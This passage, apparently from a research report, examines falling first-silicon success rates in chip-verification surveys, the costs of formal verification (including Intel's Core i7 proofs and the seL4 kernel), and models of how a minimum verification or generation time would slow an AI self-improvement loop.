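Siemens' accounts of the 2024 method conflict. Verification Academy's 2024 *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* describes a random sample from several industry lists, which is the old method. The later methodology paper dates the change from that method to 2024. The later paper is more likely to be right because it was written to explain the change, but the conflict is another reason not to rely heavily on the 2024 figure.

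The 2026 figure is also based on few successes, since 5% of 320 is 16 people. For a simple random sample, the standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 320), or about 1.2 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 2.6% to 7.4%. A formula better suited to small percentages gives about 3% to 8%.

Both ranges assume that the participants were drawn independently and at random from all custom-chip projects, that no two described the same project, and that everyone answered the question correctly. The first assumption is probably false, because people who sign up with a sample provider are not a random selection of chip engineers. The true uncertainty is therefore larger, but the formula cannot be used to calculate by how much.

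Even so, the fall between 2024 and 2026 more likely reflects a change in the industry or in who answered the survey than chance. The difference of 9.4 points is about four standard errors if 300 custom-chip participants answered the question in 2024, and about three if only 150 did.

### What might explain the fall

Foster argues that chips now combine many processors, accelerators and software, and that faults increasingly arise where these parts interact. Participants in the 2026 study reported that logic errors, firmware, safety features, security and power had all contributed to respins. In Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study*, Foster describes how every block can pass its tests and the software can start in emulation, yet the finished product still fails under real conditions. He cautions that the study does not establish that any individual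 factor lowers first-silicon success, and that each of his measures can be interpreted in more than one way.

In the 2014 survey, smaller designs were less likely than larger ones to succeed the first time, as Foster recalls in Siemens' *Conclusion* (2017). This suggests that complexity alone doesn't determine the outcome. Larger projects may have had better methods or more experienced teams, in which case the amount and quality of checking matter as well as the complexity of the design.

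Companies may also be checking each chip less. Matt Graham of Cadence told Semiconductor Engineering that some companies had gone from one chip every 18 months to four or five a year, without hiring four times as many people. Foster adds that the decline is especially large among carmakers, cloud companies and consumer brands that used to buy chips and now design their own. He thinks they underestimate verification and lack the experience of older chipmakers. Either trend could lower the average even if verifying a given chip has not become harder.

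#### A wider idea of success

Siemens has not redefined first-silicon success, since the wording of the repeated questions has stayed the same, but participants may have started to apply the definition more strictly. eeNews Europe's *Is first pass success possible for silicon IP* advises engineers to agree on a definition of first-pass success with managers and customers at the start, which implies that definitions vary between companies. An engineer responsible for a whole system might count a respin for poor power use that a logic specialist would leave out. Such differences could explain part of the drop when recruitment changed in 2024. They are a weaker explanation for the later drop, because Siemens recruited in the same way both times.

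#### Different people answering

The survey's figures on processors suggest that the sample changed even between 2024 and 2026. Among custom-chip projects, the share with at least one embedded processor was 68% in 2020, 84% in 2024 and 97% in 2026. For FPGA projects, it was 69%, 65% and 98% in the same years. FPGA projects worldwide are unlikely to have changed that much in two years, after no increase in the previous four. More likely, Siemens reached a different group of people, or they understood the question differently. An especially large number of participants in the 2026 survey worked on processors, graphics chips and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to verify.

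This shift could account for some of the fall in first-silicon success, but probably not all of it. Suppose only the mix changed, and success rates stayed constant for custom chips with and without processors. To produce overall rates of both 14.4% and 5%, projects without processors would have to succeed about 75% of the time and projects with them about 3%. A gap that wide is implausible, especially if small designs do worse than large ones. But the mix could also have changed in other ways, such as towards newer companies or more ambitious chips.

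The best evidence of a real decline in first-silicon success is from 2022, before the change in recruitment. Verification Academy's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* for 2022 gives a margin of error of 3.7 points for the whole sample, and that year's rate of 24% is clearly below the usual 30%. However, the 2018 rate was nearly as low and recovered two years later. The mix of regions also changed over those two years, with the four main regions each supplying between 16% and 32% of participants in 2018 and between 21% and 26% in 2020. First-silicon success has probably fallen somewhat since 2020, but the survey data are not enough to show by how much.

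#### The sponsor's interest

Siemens sells verification tools, so it gains when companies worry about verification. Siemens (2025) uses the survey's results in product slides, and *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success* (Flaherty) reports that a Siemens executive called the 2024 figure "astonishing and shocking" while presenting new tools. Siemens says that it left its own customer list out of the 2022 and 2024 samples and had Wilson Research Group run the surveys. Siemens had the same commercial interest when it reported a steady 30%, so this interest alone does not explain the fall. It is a better reason to be wary of how Siemens interprets the numbers, particularly when it proposes one of its own products as the remedy.

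#### Respins by choice

Some respins are a deliberate way of testing. Tech Design Forum's *Early tape-out* (2014) discusses whether teams that expect a respin should send the design for manufacture sooner and use the returned chips to speed up verification. Real chips run tests far faster than simulators do, as with the Pentium 4. Semiconductor Engineering notes that large companies designing advanced chips for their own use often budget for a respin. This makes the survey's numbers harder to interpret, because a failed first version may mean that manufacture was the cheapest test available.

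Attitudes to respins also differ between companies and can change. According to SemiWiki, Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, told an investor conference that he had just introduced a rule that the first version of a chip must go to production, and that Intel had not had that culture before. If Intel's first-version success rate rises under this rule, part of the rise will come from engineers testing for longer before tapeout, which may not bring the chip to market any sooner.

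For the speed of self-improvement, the time from the start of a design to a working chip matters more than the first-silicon success rate. A team that tapes out early by skipping three months of testing, then needs a six-month respin, finishes three months later than a team that does the testing and needs no respin. If the skipped testing would have taken nine months, taping out early saves three months even with the respin. The survey does not cover how long the whole process took, and a company trying to build its next AI chip quickly could reasonably choose either to test longer or to tape out early and risk a respin.

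## What can formal methods prove, and what does a proof cost?

Formal verification proves mathematically that a design satisfies a stated property in every case the model allows. It exposed the Pentium 4's rare multiplication fault. If proofs took little time and computing power, an AI could check some changes to its own chips or software completely, without long test runs. The main methods are equivalence checking, model checking and theorem proving.

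### Equivalence checking

Equivalence checking proves that two versions of a circuit always give the same outputs. Chip designers use it to check that the logic gates still match the RTL after software has rearranged them to save space or time. The RTL serves as the specification, so nobody has to write a new one.

Suppose a circuit has three inputs, a, b and c, each 0 or 1. The first version computes (a AND b) OR (a AND c). A design tool replaces it with a AND (b OR c), which needs two gates instead of three. To compare the two versions, a checker sends the same inputs to both and connects their outputs to an exclusive-or gate, which outputs 1 only when its two inputs differ. It then runs a satisfiability (SAT) solver, a program that looks for values of a, b and c that make the exclusive-or gate output 1.

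The solver assumes a value for one input, works out what follows, and assumes another value only when it has to.

| Assumed values | First version | Second version | Input combinations covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| a = 1, b = 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| a = 1, b = 0, c = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a = 1, b = 0, c = 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When a is 0, both versions output 0 whatever b and c are, so one step covers half of the combinations. The last column adds up to eight, which is every combination, so the four rows prove that no input makes the versions differ.

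If the tool had mistakenly replaced the OR in the second version with exclusive-or, the solver would have found that a = b = c = 1 gives 1 in the first version and 0 in the second. An engineer could confirm this counterexample with a single simulation.

Modern solvers also learn from each dead end, and they often handle circuits with far too many possible inputs to list. In the worst case the work still grows exponentially, and multipliers are notoriously hard. For circuits with memory, checkers usually match each memory bit in one version with a bit in the other and compare only the logic between them, which avoids following the circuit through long sequences of states. These checks prove only that the two versions are equivalent, so if the RTL multiplies wrongly, gates that match it will too.

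### Model checking

Model checking proves that a design can never reach a state that breaks a given property. For example, a queue that holds up to four messages might store its count in three bits. Three bits can represent any number from 0 to 7, so one property worth proving is that the count never exceeds 4.

The checker starts with the empty queue and adds every state that the circuit can reach in one clock cycle with any input. It then does the same from the new states. After four rounds it has found the counts 0 to 4, and a fifth round adds nothing. The property therefore holds for every sequence of reads and writes, however long. If the designer had forgotten to block writes to a full queue, the fifth round would have reached a count of 5, and the checker would have returned five writes in a row as a counterexample.

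Real designs have too many states to list, so model checkers use formulas that each describe a large set of states. These formulas can outgrow the computer's memory. SemiWiki notes that the tools can fail to reach a conclusion on complex designs, and recommends using them on critical components and simulating the rest. *Neural Model Checking* (2024) points out that engineers often settle for bounded model checking, which covers only a fixed number of clock cycles. It would find the fault in the queue only if the bound were at least five cycles.

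An invariant, which is a statement that is true at the start and that every step preserves, can remove the need to search through the states. "The count is at most 4" is an invariant of the correct queue, because the count starts at 0 and the circuit accepts a write only when the count is below 4. A solver can confirm this by checking a single clock cycle. In a large design, the hard part is finding an invariant that is strong enough.

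### Theorem proving

A model checker would have to start again for a queue of eight messages, but a theorem can cover every size at once. For a queue of size n, it can state that if the count starts at 0 and the circuit accepts a write only when the count is below n, the count never exceeds n. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) explains that a person or a program writes the proof and a proof assistant checks it. The assistant accepts a step only if it follows from definitions and earlier results by the rules of logic.

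In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) used the proof assistant Isabelle to verify an operating-system kernel. They chose this method because it can handle properties and numbers of states that automatic tools cannot, but it required people to supply the ideas. Such work is also hard to schedule because, as *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) notes, nobody using a proof assistant knows how close they are to finishing.

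### Finding a proof and checking it

Finding a proof is usually much harder than checking one. Once someone has proposed an invariant, a checker only has to confirm that it holds at the start, that each step preserves it and that it implies the desired property. Some model checkers now output an invariant or similar evidence as a certificate, which a separate program can check. *Stratified Certification for k-Induction* (2022) found in its experiments that checking the certificates took significantly less time than the original model checking. *Certifying Phase Abstraction* (2024) also found that certification added very little overhead on problems from a hardware model checking competition.

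A certificate's validity doesn't depend on how it was found. *Neural Model Checking* trained neural networks to propose certificates for 194 standard hardware problems and used a solver to check them. A badly trained network may fail to produce a valid certificate, but a sound solver will reject any certificate for a false property. Isabelle can also export its proofs so that a small, simple program can check them independently. People could therefore accept a proof from an AI they did not trust, provided they trusted the checker and agreed that the theorem was the right one.

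Even when a proof is quick to check, finding it can take a long time, and the developer can't rely on the change until then. But a more capable AI could speed up that search much more than it could speed up a physical experiment.

### Intel's Core i7

Intel had used formal verification for years to supplement simulation. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification* (Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, 2009) describes how it went further for the Core i7. The project covered the execution cluster, the part of the processor that does the calculations for more than 2,700 microinstructions. These are the simple steps that make up a program's instructions.

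The engineers mainly used symbolic simulation. An ordinary simulator puts a 0 or a 1 on each wire, while a symbolic simulator can put a variable there and carry formulas through the circuit. One run then covers every value of the variables, so in principle it can cover all 2^160 possible pairs of inputs to an operation on two 80-bit numbers. Most microinstructions were simple enough for this to work directly. For multiplication and division, the engineers had to split the calculation into smaller steps and verify each one.

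They also had to prove that the control circuits behaved as the calculations assumed. This took an invariant with about 800 parts, largely because the chip saves power by stopping the clocks in idle circuits.

The proof took about twenty person-years, with five to eight people working at a time. Kaivola and colleagues considered the team comparable in size to a normal testing team for such a cluster, or slightly larger. By their account, a new processor design typically occupies more than 500 engineers for two to three years, or at least 1,000 person-years, so the proof took at most about 2% of the labour of a project that size. Intel still used simulation early in the project and for some stress tests, but it dropped coverage-driven testing, which is usually the main method of checking a design.

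Three of the cluster's bugs reached the first chips, fewer than from any other cluster. One was in logic that the team had not finished verifying at tapeout. Intel taped out the chip before the whole proof was done, and most of the work on the cluster's stored state came afterward.

The rest of the processor may have been harder to verify. Symbolic simulation suits execution units, which are fairly self-contained, but works less well where many parts of a circuit depend on one another. The team also had reusable code and experience from earlier processors. Kaivola and colleagues expected later projects to be considerably easier, and formal verification of execution engines became standard at Intel.

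They also explain why a modest amount of formal verification may save little time. Coverage-driven testing relies on the hope that tests aimed at known situations will also exercise situations nobody listed. So if engineers prove part of a design correct, they still have to run tests through that part to reach unlisted situations elsewhere. Intel saved the testing effort by replacing coverage-driven testing for an entire cluster.

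In the 2022 Siemens survey, 35% of custom-chip projects used formal property checking and 32% used automatic formal checks, according to SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification*. The automatic tools look for standard problems, such as deadlocks or wrongly connected blocks, and don't require an engineer to write the properties. Neither category covers equivalence checking, which Siemens' *Part 11* treats as a separate kind of tool. Siemens' *Part 9* reports that property checking is considerably more common on designs with over 10 million gates.

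Sigasi, citing the 2024 survey, puts growth at about 5.8% a year for property checking and 8.7% for the automatic checks. If property checking kept growing at that rate from 2022, about 44% of projects would use it in 2026. This is a rough guess, especially because the survey's recruitment changed in 2024.

These numbers count every project that uses the tools, including any that prove only a few properties of one block. Murphy (2024), in *An Enduring Growth Challenge for Formal Verification*, writes that ready-made checks account for about half of reported use and that difficult proofs still need specialists. His article draws on comments from the head of Axiomise, a company that sells the services of such specialists, but Kaivola and colleagues also called some of the necessary skills "something of a black art".

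### The seL4 kernel

A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine every program on the machine. The seL4 kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly. Klein and colleagues proved that the C code does only what an abstract specification allows. They first proved that a detailed design met the specification, then that the C code met the design.

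| Part of the work | Size | Labour in person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 8,700 lines of C | 2.2 |
| Proof specific to seL4 | About 165,000 lines | 11 |
| General tools and libraries for the proof | Most of a further 35,000 lines | 9 |

The proof specific to seL4 took five times as much labour as developing the kernel. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, says the proof covered 7,500 lines of the kernel's C code, which works out at about 22 lines of proof per line of code. Klein and colleagues estimated that a similar proof for another kernel would take six person-years, because they could reuse their methods and tools.

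Most of the difficulty came from invariants, which took 80% of the effort in the first stage. The team proved more than 150 of them, and each had to hold across the whole kernel. If the kernel keeps a list of waiting programs, for example, the proof has to show that no other operation can damage the list.

Student projects and a version for another processor had exposed 16 defects in the C code before its verification began in earnest. The proof exposed another 144. Many of these were typing mistakes or misreadings of the design, but some could have crashed the kernel or made it insecure. Thorough testing would have found more than 16, so the comparison somewhat overstates the proof's advantage over testing.

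*Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025) puts the cost of seL4 at about $350 per line of code, or roughly $3 million for the kernel. That is well below the tens of millions that a chip respin costs. But the kernel is tiny by chip-design standards (the Pentium 4 took over a million lines of RTL), and the paper considers the cost too high for most software systems.

### What a proof leaves out

A proof covers only the properties someone has stated. Reddi and Tschand translate "The FIFO should never overflow" (a FIFO is a queue) into a formal property that requires the count to equal the queue's capacity whenever the queue signals that it is full and something tries to write to it. A faulty queue could accept the write, overwrite its oldest message and leave the count unchanged. It would lose data but satisfy the property, so a model checker would pass it.

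Intel's engineers made mistakes of this kind too. Their proofs missed the three bugs that reached the first Core i7 chips and two more that tests of the full chip caught. Three of these five misses came from incorrect formal specifications. In one case, the design and the specification had both inherited material from an earlier project and lacked an intended change, so they matched and the proof succeeded. In another, the cluster correctly followed a protocol for working with its neighbour, but the protocol was wrong. Kaivola and colleagues thought that automatically comparing their specifications with the separate reference model used in simulation would probably have exposed at least two of the three errors.

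After the Spectre and Meltdown vulnerabilities drew attention to processors that leak data, Bar Kama and Kaivola of Intel used symbolic simulation in a new way and found previously unknown potential leaks in the execution cluster. By then, Intel had been formally verifying execution engines in virtually all its Core projects for two decades, according to their paper, *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation* (2021). The earlier proofs could be valid, since a circuit can compute every result correctly and still leak data.

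A proof also depends on assumptions about everything around the design. Klein and colleagues assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the boot code and the hardware were all correct. Intel's proofs relied on assumptions about how the rest of the chip behaved, so the engineers checked each one automatically during simulations of the full chip. Many turned out to need refinement. The proofs replaced much of the testing inside the cluster, but the engineers still needed simulation to check whether the proofs applied to the real design.

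Writing a specification is easier than writing the system when the specification is much simpler. The abstract specification of seL4 is about a third the size of the C code and uses simpler concepts, so it is easier for people to review. Formal methods could verify the chips and much of the supporting code for a language model, but they could not prove that a new model was an improvement, because nobody has such a specification for a good language model.

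### Repairing a proof after a change

Self-improvement consists of changes, so its speed depends most on how much work it takes to verify the next version. Intel re-ran its Core i7 proofs automatically as the design changed, a representative selection every night and the complete set every week. This took a fraction of the computing needed for the usual simulation tests. But when a change breaks a proof, somebody has to repair it. Klein and colleagues describe several such repairs.

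| Change to seL4 | Work to make the change | Work to repair the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisations | Not given | Low, roughly in proportion to the change |
| A new command that combines existing ones | One day | Less than one person-week |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Several person-months | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
| Single-use permissions to reply to a message | Not given, under 5% of the code | About one person-year |

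If "several" means three to six person-months, re-proving the third change took between three and eight times as long as making it. The last change was small, but re-proving the kernel after it took 17% as much effort as the original proof. The kernel had created and deleted permissions only under carefully controlled conditions, but the new feature did so on the fly. This broke invariants that other parts of the proof relied on, and the team had to re-prove the revised invariants for the whole kernel.

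A proof can discourage improvements to the code it covers. *QED at Large* (2020) quotes a review of the seL4 kernel's history, which found that verification "creates a powerful disincentive to changing the kernel". By 2023 seL4's proofs had grown to well over a million lines, and *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) argues that new security features must disturb them as little as possible. This is partly offset because verified code no longer needs fixes for the kinds of fault the proof rules out.

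Larger systems make the problem worse. A study of seL4 and other large proofs, described in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, found that the size of a proof grows roughly with the square of the size of the statement it proves. A specification ten times as long would then need a proof about a hundred times as long. Ten separate modules, each with a specification of the original size, would need only ten times as much proof, plus a proof that they work together. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* recommends small modules with simple interfaces for this reason, and they also keep most repairs local.

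The labour figures for seL4 come from human experts in 2009, and AI agents can now repair some proofs much faster. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports that agents re-proved xv6, a small teaching kernel, after changes to its code, taking a median of 35 minutes of agent time. Nearly all the repairs were mechanical. The slowest took 12.2 hours and followed an update that changed the specification as well as the code.

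## How much would verification slow a self-improvement loop?

Amdahl's law gives the simplest estimate of how much a slow step holds back a process. If a share p of a job becomes s times faster and the rest keeps its old speed, the whole job becomes S times faster, where

S = 1/((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose checking takes half of a self-improvement loop's time and AI makes everything else ten times faster. The loop then speeds up by a factor of 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. Even if everything else became instant, the loop would run only twice as fast. If checking took 10% of the time, the maximum speedup would be a factor of 10, and at 1% it would be a factor of 100.

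Siemens' surveys put verification at about half of project time, so it is tempting to conclude that AI could at most double the speed of chip design. That doesn't follow, because the law needs the share of the critical path, which is the longest chain of steps that have to wait for one another. Design and checking overlap. Imagine a 12-month project in which designers work from the start to month 9, and verification engineers from month 3 to month 12. Each group works for nine months, so checking is half of the work. If design became instant, the engineers could start at once and finish in nine months. The project would be only a third faster. (The gain would be larger if they had spent some of those nine months waiting for designers.)

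The limit could also be much higher than 2, because AI might speed up much of the checking too. If checking took half of a project's time, without overlapping other work, and AI could speed up three-quarters of that half, only an eighth of the project would keep its old speed and the limit would be 8. A survey finding that checking takes half the time is therefore compatible with very different limits.

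The sceptic in the 2012 LessWrong dispute about Intel avoided this problem by starting from elapsed time. If each year of progress in chips needs a solid month of computing, removing the humans leaves only that month, so progress runs 12 times faster. The sceptic thought this too slow for a "hard takeoff", meaning an abrupt jump to superhuman AI, but still pretty fast. The month was a supposition, and the estimate leaves out manufacturing and assumes that the computing time stays constant as chips improve.

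### Generation time

Amdahl's law describes a single speed-up, but in a feedback loop each improvement can also speed up the next, so small differences in timing could have much larger effects. Economists often model such a loop as dA/dt = kA^r, where A is the AI's capability and k and r are constants. When r is 1, growth is exponential. When r is greater than 1, A reaches infinity at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity.

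Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to become literally infinite. A singularity in a model is a sign that something outside the model has to take over before that date. His main objection is that the equation lets every improvement feed back immediately, whereas a real loop takes time to go round. He therefore uses a difference equation, which moves in steps:

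A(n+1) = A(n) + f(A(n)).

Here A(n) is capability after n iterations of the loop, and f gives the improvement a system of that capability can make in one iteration.

If capability A starts at 1 and grows continuously at a rate equal to its square, dA/dt = A², it reaches infinity after one unit of time. If growth instead happens in steps, with each cycle of the loop taking one unit of time and adding A², capability has reached only 2 by then. It goes on to 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This is much faster than exponential growth, but capability is still finite at any given date because the loop has completed only finitely many cycles.

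The trips need not all take the same time, however. Ord writes T(n) for the generation time of the nth trip, and proves that capability reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

- the generation times T(1) + T(2) + T(3) + … add up to a finite total
- the improvements add up to an infinite total.

If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many trips around the loop fit in before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so capability stays finite. If the total is finite, infinitely many trips fit within that time, and capability passes every level as long as the improvements add up to infinity. Generation times of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 1, but the sum of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on grows without limit, though very slowly.

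Any fixed minimum generation time therefore rules out a singularity. If checking a new system always takes at least a month, at most 120 generations fit into ten years, however clever the systems become. Growth can still be faster than exponential, as the squaring example shows.

The theorem describes what happens in the limit, and it can be a poor guide to speed. Ord contrasts two loops to show how sharp the conditions are. In the first, generation times fall as 1/n and each trip multiplies A by 2^A. This loop has no singularity, but if A starts at 1, it reaches 2^2059 after four trips, which take about 2.1 units of time. In the second, generation times fall slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, and the nth trip adds only 1/n to A. This loop has a singularity, but only after about 100 units of time, and the first million trips add only about 14 to A. For anyone worried about the next few years,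 the loop without the singularity is much more concerning.

Ord thinks a floor on generation time, the time one trip around the loop takes, is a particularly likely limit on real growth. A trip can take seconds for rewriting the code that surrounds a model, months for improving its main training, or decades for replacing the machines that print chips. He expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements soon if nothing else about the AI changes. Once generation time reaches its floor, a loop that multiplies capability by a constant factor on each trip grows exponentially. Ord finds this plausible, and sketches a sequence in which growth starts at a human pace, accelerates as generation times fall, continues at a fast exponential rate and then levels off.

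Checking is one possible source of the floor, along with manufacturing and training. Developers could try to avoid it by starting the next generation before finishing checks on the last. This would produce new systems more often, but would not shorten the delay before an improvement can contribute to further ones. Ord also considers a continuous equation in which progress at any moment depends on capability a fixed time earlier. It too can produce faster-than-exponential growth but no singularity.

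The process could still be fast. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, the world would make a decade of progress each year.

### Solomonoff's doublings with a floor

*The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) gave an early model of an explosion driven by faster computers. Solomonoff assumed that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every four years when human computer scientists do the work, and that the rate of improvement is proportional to the number of scientists, human or artificial. Money spent on AI adds artificial scientists, who make computing cheaper, so the same money buys more of them. His equations reach infinity after 4.62, 11.11 or 21.51 years, depending on how much people spend on AI. He warned that such infinities usually mean the equations have stopped being valid.

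Ord retells the idea with simpler numbers. Each doubling of computer speed takes half as long as the last, as it does for Yudkowsky's researchers, who run on the chips they design. If the first doubling takes 24 months, infinitely many fit into 48 months.

If no doubling can take less than three months, because someone has to build and check the new computers, the doublings take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, and then 3 months each. This schedule is the same as the one without a minimum until month 45, after four doublings. At month 48, after a fifth doubling, computers are 32 times faster than at the start instead of infinitely fast. From then on, their speed doubles four times a year, or grows 16-fold.

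| Shortest possible doubling | Speed at month 48 | Growth per year afterwards | Speed at month 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | Infinite | – | – |
| 3 months | 32 times | 16 times | 8,192 times |
| 6 months | 16 times | 4 times | 256 times |
| 12 months | 8 times | 2 times | 32 times |
| 24 months (no acceleration) | 4 times | 1.4 times | 8 times |

By month 72, computers are 256 times faster with a three-month floor than with a one-year floor. But even with the one-year floor, growth is still much faster than the old rate of one doubling every two years.

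These figures treat the three months as a minimum that has no effect on longer doublings. If checking instead comes after the research, it slows the loop from early on. Suppose the first 24 months consist of 21 months of research, which halves with each doubling, and three months of checking, which stays fixed. The doublings then take 24, 13.5, 8.25 and about 5.6 months. Only three are complete by month 48, so computers are 8 times faster rather than 32. The doubling time still approaches three months, an eighth of the original 24, as Amdahl's law would predict with an eighth of the time fixed.

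In Solomonoff's example, as Ord tells it, each generation also exactly doubles computer speed. A developer facing a fixed three-month check would have a reason to make more changes in each generation. If each generation quadrupled computer speed instead, speed would grow by a factor of 256 a year with the same three-month check. But a larger change is likely to contain more faults and take longer to check.

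### Can researchers make up for scarce experiments?

A minimum generation time limits how soon results arrive. The computing power available for experiments can also limit checking. The speed of the loop then depends on whether more or better researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments.

Economists describe this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES). Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply it to AI research. Write K for the computing power available for research, L for research labour by people or AI, and F for the effective research effort they produce together:

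F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

The constant γ sets the weight on computing, and the elasticity σ measures how easily labour can replace computing. If σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and enough labour can raise research effort without limit. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed supply of computing limits research effort however much labour there is. At σ = 1, the formula becomes F = K^γ × L^(1 − γ), and research effort again has no limit.

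The table gives some examples for equal weights (γ = 0.5), with computing fixed and research effort starting at 1.

| Elasticity σ | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no substitution) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 30 | No limit |

At σ = 0.5 the formula is the same as Amdahl's law with half of the job fixed, so the law's twofold limit on speedup is one case among many. That limit is too low if good judgement about which experiments to run can replace many of them.

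#### Estimates for AI companies

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to wages. The more easily a company can replace staff with computing, the more it should respond by buying extra computing per employee. They had 27 observations, each for one company in one year.

Their basic model gave an elasticity of 2.58, which makes computing and labour strong substitutes. They then assumed that researchers need experiments close to the size of the latest models. A unit of computing buys fewer such experiments as models grow, so the price of an experiment rose faster than wages even though computing itself got cheaper. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the standard error was 0.18, so the estimate is consistent with zero,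 meaning no substitution.

The two estimates have opposite implications. A software explosion is possible with σ above 1 if returns to research are high enough, but with σ below 1 it requires ideas to get easier to find as AI improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this condition fairly implausible, since it would allow an explosion even with a constant number of human researchers.

Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research computing, so they assumed it was a third of training computing at every company in every year, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. This especially weakens the version with large experiments, because it amounts to assuming that the number of such experiments each company could run never changed. There is also reason to doubt the basic model, because if it were right, accounting for the size of training runs should not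 have changed its answer so much.

Two more recent papers leave the question open. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that the limited data suggest a software explosion is impossible if experiments need proportionally more computing as training runs grow, but that it is unclear whether they do. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats experimental computing as a bottleneck only if it strongly complements model capabilities.

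The disagreement is therefore largely about whether small experiments can replace large ones. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson argue that as software becomes more efficient, each experiment needs less computing, so a fixed stock of computers can run more of them. They note that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing. AI researchers might also remove bugs before an experiment starts and stop it once the answer is clear.

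Whitfill and Wu reply to the point about efficiency in their second version. If better software lets a company train a larger model with the same computers, an experiment near the size of that model takes as much compute as before. Researchers who extrapolate from experiments a thousandth of the size can run a thousand times as many, but they get that increase only once. For the number to keep growing, AI would have to get steadily better at extrapolating. How much a small experiment can show about a large model is an empirical question, and the answer depends on the kind of change being tested.

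Eth and Davidson estimate from past data that each doubling of cumulative research produces about 1 to 4 doublings of software. They lower this to about 0.5 to 2 to account for a fixed stock of computers, which limits experiments. Progress accelerates only if the figure is above 1, so this limit could determine whether progress accelerates or slows down.

Progress could still be rapid even as it slowed. If returns were 0.7 and the first doubling took a month, each doubling would take about 35% longer than the one before, but software would improve roughly thirtyfold in a little under a year.

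#### When only people can check

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies the same kind of function to research tasks instead of labour and computing. AI can do some of the tasks and only people can do the rest. His baseline elasticity between tasks is 0.61, with a range of 0 to 0.83, and he cites other models that use 0.5 to 0.67. These are all below 1, so the tasks left to people eventually limit how much the automated tasks can contribute.

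In Tadepalli's formula, if only people can do a share h of the tasks and AI does the rest in unlimited quantities, research can become at most h^(−1/(1 − σ)) times faster than with people alone, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Suppose that only people can do the checking, that it is half of all tasks, and that every human researcher moves to it. The maximum speedup is then 2 with no substitution between tasks, as under Amdahl's law, and about 5.9 with Tadepalli's baseline elasticity. If checking is a tenth of all tasks, the two limits are 10 and about 370.

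If humans keep doing a constant share of the work, self-improvement always has a ceiling, so an explosion requires that share to keep shrinking. It also requires AI to become more efficient, because otherwise the same computers have to cover more and more tasks. Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for AI's growing range of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, and an explosion requires both to be above 1. When he drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, an explosion occurred in 49% of 200,000 draws, but he cautions that this figure is not a probability.

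Tadepalli deliberately leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments and training, so his results are more relevant to human review than to checks that require running something. In any of the draws where his two conditions hold, a lack of experiments could still prevent an explosion.

### Retraining as a model for checking

Training a new model, like verification, makes developers wait before they can use the result. In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson estimated how much the wait for training would slow a software intelligence explosion.

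One estimate starts from a rough guess that software has to double five times before the pace of software progress doubles. To double the pace of the whole loop, developers must also halve the training time. They can do this by using one doubling of training efficiency to train an equally good model in half the time, instead of a better model in the same time. The pace of the loop then doubles after six doublings of software rather than five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer.

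The delay from retraining matters more in a faster explosion. If the pace of software progress would otherwise double each time software doubles, with retraining software must double twice before the pace doubles.

Davidson also built a spreadsheet model in which AI research suddenly becomes fully automated while training still takes 100 days. Retraining then lengthens the explosion from about 5 months to about 16. If the first training run takes 30 days instead, the explosion takes about 10 months. The slowdown is much larger than the 20% in the gradual version because developers have not had time to shorten their training runs before the explosion starts.

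Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably delay a software explosion rather than prevent it, because each run can be shorter than the last. Ord accepts this reasoning but expects training time to reach a lower limit eventually. By his theorem, growth could become infinite only if the length of training runs approached zero quickly enough.

Checks that are large computations, such as simulations or benchmark runs, could get shorter in the same way, because developers can use part of each efficiency gain to finish them sooner. This works only if they can split the computation across machines or reduce the number of steps, which Davidson also had to assume for training. Gains in software efficiency don't shorten a check that consists of waiting for a factory or for a machine to show signs of wear.

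### When each improvement is harder to check

So far the checks have stayed the same or become easier. They might instead become harder, because a more capable system does more things that could go wrong.

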